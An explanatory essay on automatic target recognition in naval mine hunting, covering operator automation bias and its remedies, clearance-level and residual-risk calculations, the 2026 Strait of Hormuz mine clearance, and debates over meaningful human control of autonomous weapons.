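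Knocton, however, notes in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* that the many false alarms from mine-detection software tend to reduce operators' trust in it. An operator who has just rejected nine rocks in a row may rely on the software too little and reject the mine that follows. The same operator may still rely on it too much in areas where it marks nothing.

Operators also respond to what they think their commanders want. Wylie and Mackie surveyed active-sonar operators for *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting* (1972) and found that the operators' thresholds for reporting a contact depended on how serious they thought a missed contact or a delay would be. A crew that hears complaints about every wasted dive will probably report fewer contacts.

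Fatigue adds to these problems. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith et al. (2025) found that fatigue affected people's performance in undersea threat detection differently from their judgement of that performance. Supervisors should therefore be cautious about relying on a tired operator's sense of how well the search is going. Overload can also have serious results in other sonar work. In *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, Facino, Vladescu and Lutteroth connect it with the 2015 collision between a Royal Navy submarine and the trawler *Karen*.

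An operator with a long list and a short deadline may approve contacts without examining them. If a commander wants all 277 contacts from the low threshold reviewed within an hour, the operator has 13 seconds for each. Such approvals are hard to tell apart from a careful review, because an operator who agrees with the software 99 per cent of the time may have stopped looking or may be working with excellent software. Records of how long each decision took can help, but an operator may also take a long time over a contact without examining it carefully.

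### Which remedies help

Hiding the software's marks until the operator has searched the image may reduce automation bias. The US Food and Drug Administration requires this order for mammograms. Kunar tested it in a second experiment with 20 students, who gave an answer for each mammogram, then saw the marks and answered again. They missed 21 per cent of the cancers, compared with 29 per cent when the marks were visible from the start, without raising more false alarms. Letting students choose whether to see the marks had worked less well in the first experiment. They asked to see them in only 34 per cent of cases and missed 32 per cent of the cancers, although they raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically.

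The gain may not carry over to mine hunting, because it came from images in which the box was in the wrong place. When a cancer had no box, the closest equivalent to a mine the software has missed, hiding the boxes at first made no clear difference. When the box was right, hiding it at first raised the share of cancers the students missed from 6 to 11 per cent, perhaps because some stuck to their first answer. If the software marked 90 of 100 mines, an operator who missed an extra 5 per cent of those would miss 4.5 more mines. The students also only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so some of their correct answers may have been based on the wrong spot.

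A crew could avoid that loss by keeping every contact that either the operator or the software reported, and letting no one person delete a contact. It would also have to ensure that the operator searched thoroughly before seeing the software's marks. Kunar cites eye-tracking research in which people who knew that the computer's marks would follow looked at less of the image beforehand.

Planting known targets shows directly whether the operator is still finding targets. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. A navy could insert simulated mines into sonar images, as Guerneve and colleagues did to test software, and place some where the software marked nothing. Planted mines also make targets less rare, which may keep operators searching for longer. However, one shift provides too little data for a precise estimate. An operator who finds 18 of 20 planted mines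 has a measured detection probability of 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. Simulated mines may also be easier to find than real ones. The crew must remove every planted contact before it sends out a vehicle or a diver.

Explaining the software's answers to operators has helped less than supporters hoped. One form of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) reports tests in which operators classified SAS images with help ranging from none to ATR with heat maps. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and made the operators slower, although half of the operators saw some use in them. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, a conference paper on such tests, reports the same result. One likely reason is that the operator can already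 see the highlight and shadow, and colouring them adds no information about what the object is.

Belgium's Royal Military Academy was more optimistic in its webinar *Interpretable AI to identify biases and build trust with end users* (2024), which presented similar heat maps, along with estimates of uncertainty, as a way to expose faults in the data and win operators' trust. The webinar dealt with a different task, dividing the seabed into types. The two positions are also compatible, since a heat map could show an engineer that a network is responding to sand ripples even if it does not help an operator judge a single contact. But more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable, and the French tests do not justify making operators wait for a heat map on every contact.

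Displaying the software's confidence has similar limits, because the raw score is not a probability. Engineers could instead show how often contacts with similar scores on similar seabeds turned out to be mines, if they have enough identified contacts to work that out. Ranking contacts by score makes sense when time may run out, but the operator then reaches the low-scoring ones when tired and expecting only rocks. If there is time to review every contact, shuffling the list stops a contact's position from hinting at its score.

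A second reader is expensive but is supported by better evidence. Kunar cites experiments in which two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue, while pairs working apart became more willing to report a cancer. Hydro International's *Automated Side-scan Data Analysis* describes a similar practice in civilian seabed surveys at the company SAIC, where a junior hydrographer scanned the data and a senior one then verified it to reduce missed targets.

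A navy short of operators could give the second reader only the contacts that the first operator rejected. In the example with nine mines and 35 false alarms, the first operator rejects about 29 contacts, which a colleague could review in only 15 minutes. If the colleague also dismisses 5 per cent of the mines, independently of the first operator, almost none of the mines that the software reported would be lost. The real benefit would be smaller, because the two will often have trouble with the same mine. The colleague would also restore about six false alarms, which would add 12 hours of inspections.

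### What a real check requires

An operator can check for missed mines only by looking at images in which the software found nothing. The operator also needs the full sonar image around each contact, the freedom to add contacts, and enough time to examine them. Asking for another pass must be a normal part of the work, because an operator who has to justify every delay will learn not to ask. The navy should use planted mines to measure how well each operator detects mines on the kind of seabed being searched, and tell operators which ones they missed, since they seldom find out in ordinary work.

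The record should keep the operator's first judgement separate from the one made after seeing the software's marks. Reviewers can then see how often the marks changed the operator's mind, and whether the change was right in cases where a camera or diver later established what the object was.

A crew without time to read every image may search a random sample of those the software left unmarked. Over many surveys, this can show whether the software is missing more mines than expected, but it does little to find mines missed in the channel being surveyed. If the software has missed one mine, an operator who reads a tenth of the unmarked images and finds 80 per cent of the mines in them has only an 8 per cent chance of finding it. The survey record should therefore show which areas a person searched and which only the software did, so that the commander does not assume a person checked the whole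 channel.

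## When a sea lane counts as cleared

A commander who declares a route safe is making a judgement about mines that nobody has seen. A crew can film and destroy a mine it has found, but no camera can confirm that a route is safe. The commander has to rely on estimates of how many mines the enemy laid and what share of them the search removed.

### Clearance level and residual risk

The clearance level is the share of the mines in an area that the work is expected to have removed. Residual risk is the chance that mines remain, or that a ship will strike one, after the work ends. The same clearance level can leave different risks, because removing 90 per cent of the mines leaves one if there were ten and ten if there were 100.

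Before a mission, planners consider the likely types of mine, the seabed and the sonar's performance at each range, then space the tracks to reach the level the commander wants. To estimate that level, they multiply the chances of success at each step. Suppose the tracks cover 98 per cent of the channel, ATR marks 90 per cent of the mines in the images, the operator accepts 95 per cent of those, and identification and neutralisation each succeed 98 per cent of the time. One complete pass then removes about 80 per cent of the mines:

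0.98 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.80

After the search, planners correct the estimate for what happened, such as gaps where the vehicle drifted off its track or images blurred by swell.

Turning a clearance level into a residual risk also requires an estimate of how many mines the enemy laid. Suppose intelligence officers expect five, and planners treat the true number as following a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. If the expected number is *λ* and the search removes each mine with probability *c*, the number left also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of *r* = *λ*(1 − *c*), and

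chance that no mine remains = *e*⁻ʳ

With five mines expected and a clearance level of 90 per cent, an average of half a mine remains, and the chance that no mines remain is *e*⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a clearance level of about 99 per cent. If planners expected 80 mines, even 99 per cent clearance would leave only a 45 per cent chance of an empty channel. Minelayers often drop mines in groups, so real numbers vary more than this model allows.

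The number of mines found is a check on the original estimate. If a search that removes 90 per cent of mines finds 12, the enemy probably laid about 13 rather than the five first estimated. On average 1.3 would then remain, and the chance that the channel is clear would fall to about 26 per cent. Finding more mines than estimated should therefore make a commander more worried about those the search missed.

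The risk to any one ship is smaller than the risk that a mine remains. In a channel two kilometres wide, a ship that sets off any mine within 50 metres on either side has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering a given mine on one transit. If the expected number of remaining mines is 0.5, the risk to that ship is about 2.5 per cent. But the 138 ships that normally pass through Hormuz each day would almost certainly set off a remaining mine. A commander could reasonably send one warship through on an urgent mission and keep the same channel closed to trade.

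An average for the whole channel also may not show where the risk is highest. Suppose the search removed 95 per cent of the mines in nine tenths of the channel but only 45 per cent in a rippled strip along one edge. The overall clearance level is 90 per cent, but more than half of the remaining mines are likely to be in the strip. If ships can avoid the strip, the chance that the part of the channel they use holds no mine rises from 61 to about 80 per cent. A map of the estimated clearance level is therefore more useful to the commander than a single percentage.

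### Why a second pass may add little

A second pass gives the crew another chance to find each mine that it missed. If every pass removes each mine with the same probability *p*, and the passes are independent, then

clearance level after *n* passes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.8, the first pass leaves 20 per cent of the mines and the second leaves 20 per cent of those, so two passes remove 96 per cent.

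The passes are rarely independent, because a mine buried in mud during one pass is still buried during the next. Suppose that one mine in ten is undetectable and that a single pass removes 80 per cent of all mines on average. The pass must then remove about 89 per cent of the detectable mines (0.8 ÷ 0.9). A second pass removes 89 per cent of the detectable mines that remain, but none of the undetectable ones.

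| Passes | Clearance level if all mines are equally detectable | Clearance level if one mine in ten is undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 89% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 90% |

Smaller differences between mines have a milder effect. If half the mines lie on sand, where each pass removes 95 per cent of those present, and half lie among rocks, where each pass removes 65 per cent, the average is again 80 per cent, but two passes remove about 94 per cent of all the mines.

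Comparing the results of the two passes does not reveal the undetectable mines. Suppose a crew surveys a channel with 100 mines twice before destroying any, and finds 80 each time. If the passes were independent, about 64 mines would appear in both surveys. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap would give the right total (80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100). If ten of the mines are undetectable and each pass still finds 80, the overlap rises to about 71 and the same calculation gives 90. The crew has found 89 different mines, so it concludes that one is left when there are 11.

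The crew gains more by changing the method than by repeating it, because the same software and operator will probably miss the same type of mine again. The crew can approach from another direction, lower the sonar frequency, or use different software and a different operator. Minesweeping does not depend on sonar. If sweeping gear with a suitable signal set off 70 per cent of the 11 remaining mines, about three would be left, whereas a third sonar pass would leave ten.

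### When planners overrate the software

Planners have to take ATR's detection probability from earlier tests, and a program that did well on familiar sand may do worse in a new channel. If it marks only about 67 per cent of the mines there instead of 90, each pass in the earlier example removes 60 per cent, not 80. Even if the passes are independent, two of them remove 84 per cent of the mines, while the planners report 96.

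With five mines expected, the commander would believe the channel had an 82 per cent chance of being empty, when the true chance would be 45 per cent. A required clearance level of 95 per cent would have taken four passes, but the crew stopped after two.

The search would give little warning that the true level was lower than the planners assumed. The crew would find 4.8 mines on average at the assumed level and 4.2 at the true level, a difference nobody could notice in a single channel. A program that missed one type of mine entirely might find nothing, and the commander could easily take this as evidence that the enemy had laid no mines.

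A more cautious planner would use the lowest plausible detection probability given the test results. A program that found 45 of 50 dummy mines has a measured probability of 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 78. Using 78 lowers the clearance level after two passes to about 91 per cent and the chance that no mines remain in the channel to about 63 per cent. The commander could then decide whether another pass was worth the delay. Using the lower figure allows for the small size of the test but not for an unfamiliar seabed.

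### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz

Before the war of 2026, ships crossed the Strait of Hormuz in lanes that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted in 1968 as a Traffic Separation Scheme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran began laying mines along the main commercial routes in early April, according to *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026). On 11 April two American destroyers passed through the strait to begin the clearance. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the region, said underwater drones would follow. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised to share a safe route with shipping companies soon (*U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz*, CENTCOM, 2026).

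Two routes replaced the old lanes. The United States coordinated traffic along the coast of Oman to the south, while Iran controlled a route closer to its own coast. Citing the Financial Times, Stephen N R wrote that uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and that divers or robotic craft destroyed the suspected mines.

Estimates of the number of mines came largely from governments. On 26 June, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026) reported the IMO's estimate of about 80 in the old lanes. In a United Nations transcript, the head of the IMO said the knowledge that mines were present came from a memorandum between Iran and the United States and from information provided by several countries. That month, Germany's navy listed four mined locations reported by the American and British navies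 but said it could not verify them, according to *Scouring the Strait of Hormuz for Mines Could Take Weeks* (Saul, 2026).

The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval office that advises merchant ships, called the southern route clear in June but also confirmed a mine close to it, according to The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*. The mine may have drifted there or lain just outside the searched strip, so it does not prove the search had failed. By September, shipping executives and security advisers told the Financial Times they were confident the southern section was clear.

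On 25 August President Donald Trump announced that the navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Two days later Cooper made a narrower claim about only the old shipping lanes. Janes quotes him as saying that these routes "are free of Iranian sea mines", which is more certain than any clearance level can justify. Schuler noted that on the day Cooper spoke, JMIC still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes and said that surveys were continuing.

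Cooper did not say how many mines his forces had removed. American allies privately believed that some of an estimated 80 to 150 mines were still there, according to Bloomberg's *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free* (2026). A person familiar with the American position said those figures were out of date. US officials gave Axios a count of 11.

If the searched lanes had held 80 mines and the crews had removed 90 per cent of them, they would have found about 72. They found only 11. Iran may have laid far fewer mines than governments believed. Analysts cited by the Financial Times saw no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims about mining, and an exaggerated threat would have served Iran almost as well as a real one. The figures may also cover different areas or dates. Iran might have removed some mines itself. In June, *Shipping groups want mines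 cleared, TSS restored for normal Hormuz traffic* (Lin and Eqbali, 2026) described a preliminary peace deal under which Iran had agreed to clear the strait within 30 days. The search may instead have missed most of the mines. Without the detection probability, outsiders cannot tell from the count whether a small minefield or a poor search is more likely.

The ships that have passed through since then provide some independent evidence. Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026) reports that by 4 December CENTCOM had counted more than 4,000 commercial vessels crossing under American protection. If none of them struck a mine, the risk per transit was very probably below 3 in 4,000, because a higher risk would have produced at least one strike more than 95 per cent of the time. A risk just below that limit is small for a single ship, but at 138 ships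 a day it would still mean a strike about every ten days. The total is also weak evidence about the old lanes if many of the ships took the southern route, and some influence mines explode only after several ships have passed.

Iran disputes the claim that no ship has struck a mine. At the end of August its Revolutionary Guards said that a supertanker had hit two mines, but CENTCOM called this false. On 4 December they said that three oil tankers had struck mines since the previous night (Reuters, *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines*, 2026). Nobody had independently substantiated that week's claims when Schuler reviewed them the same day (*U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists*, 2026). Missiles and drones were also hitting ships in the strait, so a burning tanker is not in itself evidence of a mine.

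### How long a declaration lasts

A clearance level describes a channel at the time of the search, and one new mine can make it out of date. *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that, days after Cooper's announcement, American forces struck two launchers on Iran's Larak Island that held rockets carrying sea mines. *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an American aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat on 29 November before it could lay any mines. Another aircraft destroyed a second boat on 3 December. The strikes show that Iran was still trying to mine the strait, but they do not show that it had succeeded.

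CENTCOM said on 4 December that the lanes remained clear. Unless crews had recently searched them again, that statement depended on American forces having seen every minelayer since August. If there were a 2 per cent chance each week that a minelayer got through unseen, the chance that at least one had done so in the 14 weeks since Cooper's declaration would be about 25 per cent, however good the original search was.

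Repeated surveys would reduce that uncertainty, and crews could compare the new images with those from the original clearance to find objects that were not there in August.

### What captains and insurers can find out

Little public information exists about ATR's role in Hormuz. CENTCOM's April announcement mentioned underwater drones, and Cooper's August statement credited divers, special forces and aircraft, but neither they nor the Gulf News account mentioned recognition software. The navy's April contract with Domino came during the clearance, but it does not show that models retrained with the company's tools were used to search the strait. CENTCOM's public statements also give no clearance level, detection probability or figure for how much of the sonar data people examined. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether software made the declaration more or less reliable.

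Captains must still decide whether to use a lane that has been declared clear. The IMO ran a voluntary plan to evacuate stranded ships in June, but Cyprus Mail's *Ships told to stay put as IMO begins Hormuz evacuation plan* (2026) reported that the agency was not coordinating the safety of individual transits. It left Iran to route ships in the north, and Oman and the United States to route them in the south. The shipping association BIMCO (2026) noted that the plan did not override a captain's authority over the safety of the ship and crew. A captain could therefore refuse to sail, but had no way to check the mine search. The plan moved 136 ships and about 2,900 seafarers in four days before an attack on a vessel halted it.

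Shipowners treat a declaration that a lane is clear as one factor in deciding whether to sail. Schuler (2026), in *INTERTANKO*, reported that Phillip Belcher of INTERTANKO, which represents tanker owners, called clearance necessary for normal traffic but "not sufficient on its own". Belcher said that members would rely on official guidance and their own risk assessments. Owners can assess the ship's value, its crew and the recent attacks themselves, but they have to choose whose account of the number of remaining mines to trust.

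Insurers can put a price on that uncertainty. By September, cover for a typical supertanker could cost about $10 million, up to ten times the pre-war level. That price also covers missiles and drones, so we can't infer from it what insurers think of the mine clearance. *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 24 November the Swedish Club, a marine insurer, advised against non-essential transits because of escalating attacks, congestion and interference with navigation. Better evidence about the mines would not have removed those dangers.

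CENTCOM has given outsiders little information for checking its claim that the lanes are clear, even when defending it. In *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*, Hilotin observed that when CENTCOM rejected reports of mine strikes on 28 October, it did not identify the incidents it was disputing or say what period its figure of "thousands" of safe transits covered.

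Some secrecy is justified, and publishing a clearance level of 90 per cent might keep ships away even if the risk to each was small. But a navy could publish the boundaries of the area it searched and the date of the latest survey without revealing how to evade its sonar. It could also let an allied navy examine the classified estimates, including the evidence for ATR's detection probability on that seabed, and state publicly whether it agrees with them. The allies' doubts in August suggest that shipowners would have found such a review more useful than another assurance from CENTCOM.

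## What meaningful human control means

The commander who declares a channel clear is responsible for a search that planners, operators and software carried out together. Whether the commander or anyone else controlled that search depends on what control requires. Campaigners, philosophers and military researchers have debated those requirements since 2013, mostly with armed drones and missiles in mind.

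### Where the phrase comes from

The British group Article 36, which campaigns to limit the harm that weapons cause, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The UK government had promised parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and said this could be legal. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the government had to explain what human control involved, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

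The paper sets minimum requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's effects, and why the system suggested a particular object as a target. An operator must start the attack with a deliberate act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The group added that someone always sets a mission's parameters, but that this alone is not enough.

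The group Article 36 (2016) explained that it uses "meaningful" to mark a threshold that states still have to define, and that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It derived the threshold from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really have control. Roff and Moyes (2016) also put these premises to diplomats at that year's UN talks, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*.

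It is less clear what the person has to control. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines meaningful human control as control over the selection and engagement of targets. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* whether people should control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* notes that the 2013 paper also uses the phrase as a test for which weapons to ban. All these versions concern decisions to use force, but in mine hunting the more dangerous decision is often to leave an object alone.

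Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects that the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather information before an attack. Article 36 answers that the law requires a judgement about each attack, but that autonomous weapons may lead states to count ever larger operations as a single attack. One approval could then cover many separate targets.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

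Military writers often describe a person's role by its place in the "loop" in which a system senses, decides and acts. A system with a person in the loop waits for approval before acting, while one with a person on the loop acts unless that person stops it. A person in command decides whether to use the system at all, sets its aim, limits and acceptable risk, and leaves the individual choices to others. Suppose a vehicle carrying an explosive charge finds the Manta. An operator in the loop must authorise the explosion, while an operator on the loop has a few minutes to call it off. The commander may have specified only a channel, a deadline and a clearance level.

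None of these positions guarantees control. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of a person in the loop who presses a button every time a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have little time and incomplete information. On-the-loop supervision can be weaker still. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, warn that such supervision becomes perfunctory when machines act faster than people can follow, and that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override decisions already made.

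An unused veto is hard to judge, because the software may be excellent or the supervisor may be inattentive. Meaningful control depends on whether the supervisor would use the veto given a good reason, and a navy can test this by planting contacts that a careful operator would reject.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the debate should move from control to command. They think "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is mission command, in which leaders state their intent, the outcome they want and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to work out how. But recognition software receives only a threshold and cannot ask what the commander meant, as a subordinate could. A commander who wants a channel safe for tankers therefore depends on someone to turn that intent into a threshold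 and to say when the evidence for that threshold is poor.

### Four accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of everyday responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia can stop a person from responding to good reasons, and brainwashing can make the process someone else's. The philosophers extend this theory to systems of people and machines, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

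Under the condition they call tracking, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, even if those facts change. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A classifier that has learned to associate Mantas with flat sand has the same fault, even if it has not yet made a mistake.

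The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This understanding can come well before the harm. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and pilots have a duty to check beforehand that an aircraft's systems will let them do their job. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. On this account, nobody has to be nearby when the system acts.

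Amoroso and Tamburrini, who work on international law and the philosophy of science, reject a single standard for all weapons because how closely a person must be involved depends on the weapon and its use. They want people to be able to prevent failures from causing unlawful harm, to bear criminal responsibility, and to make the moral decisions about lives and property. They adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, shown here with equivalents from mine hunting.

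| Level | Who does what | Equivalent in mine hunting |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects targets and starts every attack | An operator searches the images unaided and orders each explosion |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | An operator chooses from the software's list |
| L3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve | A vehicle asks permission to destroy a particular object |
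| L4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | A vehicle destroys the object unless an operator intervenes |
| L5 | A program acts alone within limits set beforehand | A vehicle searches an area and destroys what it finds |

L1 or L2 would apply by default. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where, and how it works. L4 might be acceptable for systems that only defend against objects, such as incoming shells. L5 would be ruled out unless the limits on area and time were so tight that a person had in effect chosen the targets. Mine disposal is hard to place on this scale. A mine has nobody aboard and destroying it protects ships, which supports a looser rule, but Amoroso and Tamburrini also want stricter control over systems that rely on machine learning. Unless states agreed on an exception for mine disposal, it would require L1 or L2.

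Ekelhof, a legal scholar, writes in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice", and looks instead at how armed forces make decisions. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises Ekelhof's view as being that control is distributed across the whole process, so it does not need a direct link between a person and the weapon. In a mine search, the planner who spaces the tracks and the engineer who sets the threshold would each have some of the control. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe people's role. Ekelhof's account is realistic, but sharing control among ten people may leave none of them aware of how the whole search could fail.

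Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, would drop the concept. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2019), she writes that operators who are short of time and overwhelmed with information are very far from having meaningful control. She argues that if people are known to make errors in these conditions, it may be more ethical to launch a weapon that has passed a rigorous certification. Her best example is the cruise missile, which reliably hits fixed targets that someone has chosen and mapped in advance. She thought in 2019 that the technology for changing environments was not ready. Mines on the seabed are also fixed, but nobody has mapped them, and mine hunters have to find them. Certification would also have to keep up with software that engineers retrain every week.

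### The argument from responsibility

The usual argument for keeping a person closely involved in grave decisions is that someone should be answerable for serious harm. People deserve blame only for harm they could have foreseen and influenced, but an autonomous system can cause serious harm that no single person could both foresee and influence. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. On this view, someone with the necessary knowledge and influence must therefore stay closely involved in every grave decision.

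One objection to the first premise is that the law sometimes holds people liable without fault, and a state could compensate the victims of its weapons whoever was to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment, which condemns the act and requires intent or knowledge. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) distinguishes being blameworthy from being answerable, which means being able to explain a decision. An inquiry could demand an explanation from a commander who turned out to be blameless. The premise therefore holds for blame, but people can be responsible in other useful ways without being blameworthy.

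The second premise depends on how knowledge is divided between programmers and commanders. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a system's limits but assume that commanders will decide how to use it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the system can do. The philosopher Susanne Burri objects that conscientious commanders will use a weapon only where it can meet the conditions for permissible force, and that commanders who use it elsewhere are to blame. Johannes Himmelreich adds that a commander can control an outcome without being certain of it. On his view, a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from an order in all relevantly similar situations and would not happen without that order.

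Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must then be able to tell that the present situation is similar, which is often impossible in a cluttered, fast-changing battle. A seabed changes slowly, but the commander still may not know whether the software works there as it did in tests. The Knifefish trials covered only areas like those in which developers had tuned the software. If engineers knew this and said nothing, they would deserve some of the blame, and there would be no responsibility gap. A gap is more likely when nobody collected the evidence or had a duty to.

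A person can have knowledge of an attack and influence over it without being close to it. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep control by following proper targeting procedures, even if nobody is involved when an autonomous weapon strikes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that distance alone does not matter, but doubt that existing procedures ensure commanders understand such weapons. Others, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person decide shortly before each attack. Conditions can change after launch, as Amoroso and Tamburrini show with the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. During that time, a truck could move the radar next to a school.

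In mine hunting, this supports having someone check for divers and fishing boats just before an explosion. It gives much less reason to put a person beside the classifier, since a mine on the bottom will probably still be there the next day. A nearby operator may be blamed for a search they could not control. Kozlovski similarly argues that naming a self-driving car's safety driver as the responsible person does not satisfy tracing, because the driver also needs suitable training and a real chance to act.

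### Three mine-hunting cases

Suppose an operator approves 300 contacts an hour, or one every 12 seconds. By Article 36's standard, the operator acts deliberately but probably without enough information, much like the person who presses a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the approvals change when the contacts do. If the operator also approves planted rocks, the approvals do not track what the contacts are. Responsibility might then trace to the supervisor who set the pace, if the supervisor understood the consequences. If approval led straight to an explosion, Amoroso and Tamburrini would class this control as L3 in form but too perfunctory to count.

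Under Ekelhof's approach, what happens after the operator approves or rejects a contact matters. If a diver or camera identifies every approved contact, a careless approval wastes a dive, but the decision to destroy remains under control. No similar check corrects a careless rejection. Cummings's argument would support removing the operator and certifying the software. That would also prevent operators from wrongly rejecting real mines, provided the crew has time to inspect the extra false alarms.

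In another case, the operator has plenty of time but sees only the patch that the software chose and its score. The operator can't see the surrounding seabed or tell from the score why the system suggested the object, so this fails Article 36's requirement for information about both. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the operator can help the system respond correctly to rocks that it reports, but not to mines that it fails to report. An engineer might understand that weakness, but tracing also requires the engineer to accept responsibility for it.

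Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale is less helpful here. An operator who chooses from suggested contacts works at L2, one of their stricter levels, although the software has already filtered out what the operator will never see. They separately require systems to give operators understandable information and reasons, and a patch and a score would not meet that requirement. Ekelhof's approach would be to look for someone else who searches the unmarked images. Cummings's would be to treat the operator and the software as one system and test how many mines they find together, which is the figure the commander needs.

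Finally, suppose that a commander set the area and the threshold but never saw a contact. Article 36 would not accept this as sufficient by itself, although its 2016 paper allows that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller one on land. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it if operators choose what to destroy, but not if the vehicle finds and destroys objects alone, which would put it at L5. Ekelhof would find the arrangement normal, since control lies partly in planning. Cummings could accept it with certified software, but certification based on tests over a sandy seabed would not cover a rocky channel.

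Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask what the commander understood. A commander who knew that the higher threshold in the earlier example misses 17% of mines, and chose it because the passage was urgent, may have more control than the operator approving 300 contacts an hour. A commander who took the threshold from a default setting has very little control. If the engineers knew the software was untested on rocks but thought its use was the commander's concern, the case almost exactly matches their description of a responsibility gap. Their account handles the three cases best because it also covers mines that nobody saw. It does not specify how much the commander has to understand. Kozlovski describes this vagueness as deliberate, so that the conditions can fit different systems.

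### Making control measurable

Researchers are trying to make the concept precise enough to test, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) still calls it more a philosophy of control than a specific, actionable theory. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties to look for. People must define the conditions in which the system may operate and keep it within them. The people and the system must have compatible representations of each other and of the task. People must have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Each action must be linked to someone who is aware of being responsible. Calvert and colleagues have since developed a score for tracing, which assesses how much meaningful control each person connected with a self-driving car can exert.

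In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested whether such properties show up in what people feel and do. They put 24 drivers in a simulator with partly automated steering. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. Afterwards the drivers rated statements, including one about whether they had felt sufficient control.

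As predicted, drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to fight it for the steering wheel. But contrary to the team's prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. The sample was small and came from one university, and George and colleagues treat the results only as preliminary evidence for their method. Even so, a navy should not rely on asking operators whether they felt in control. The study also left out the property about operating conditions, which matters most when a vehicle reaches an unfamiliar seabed.

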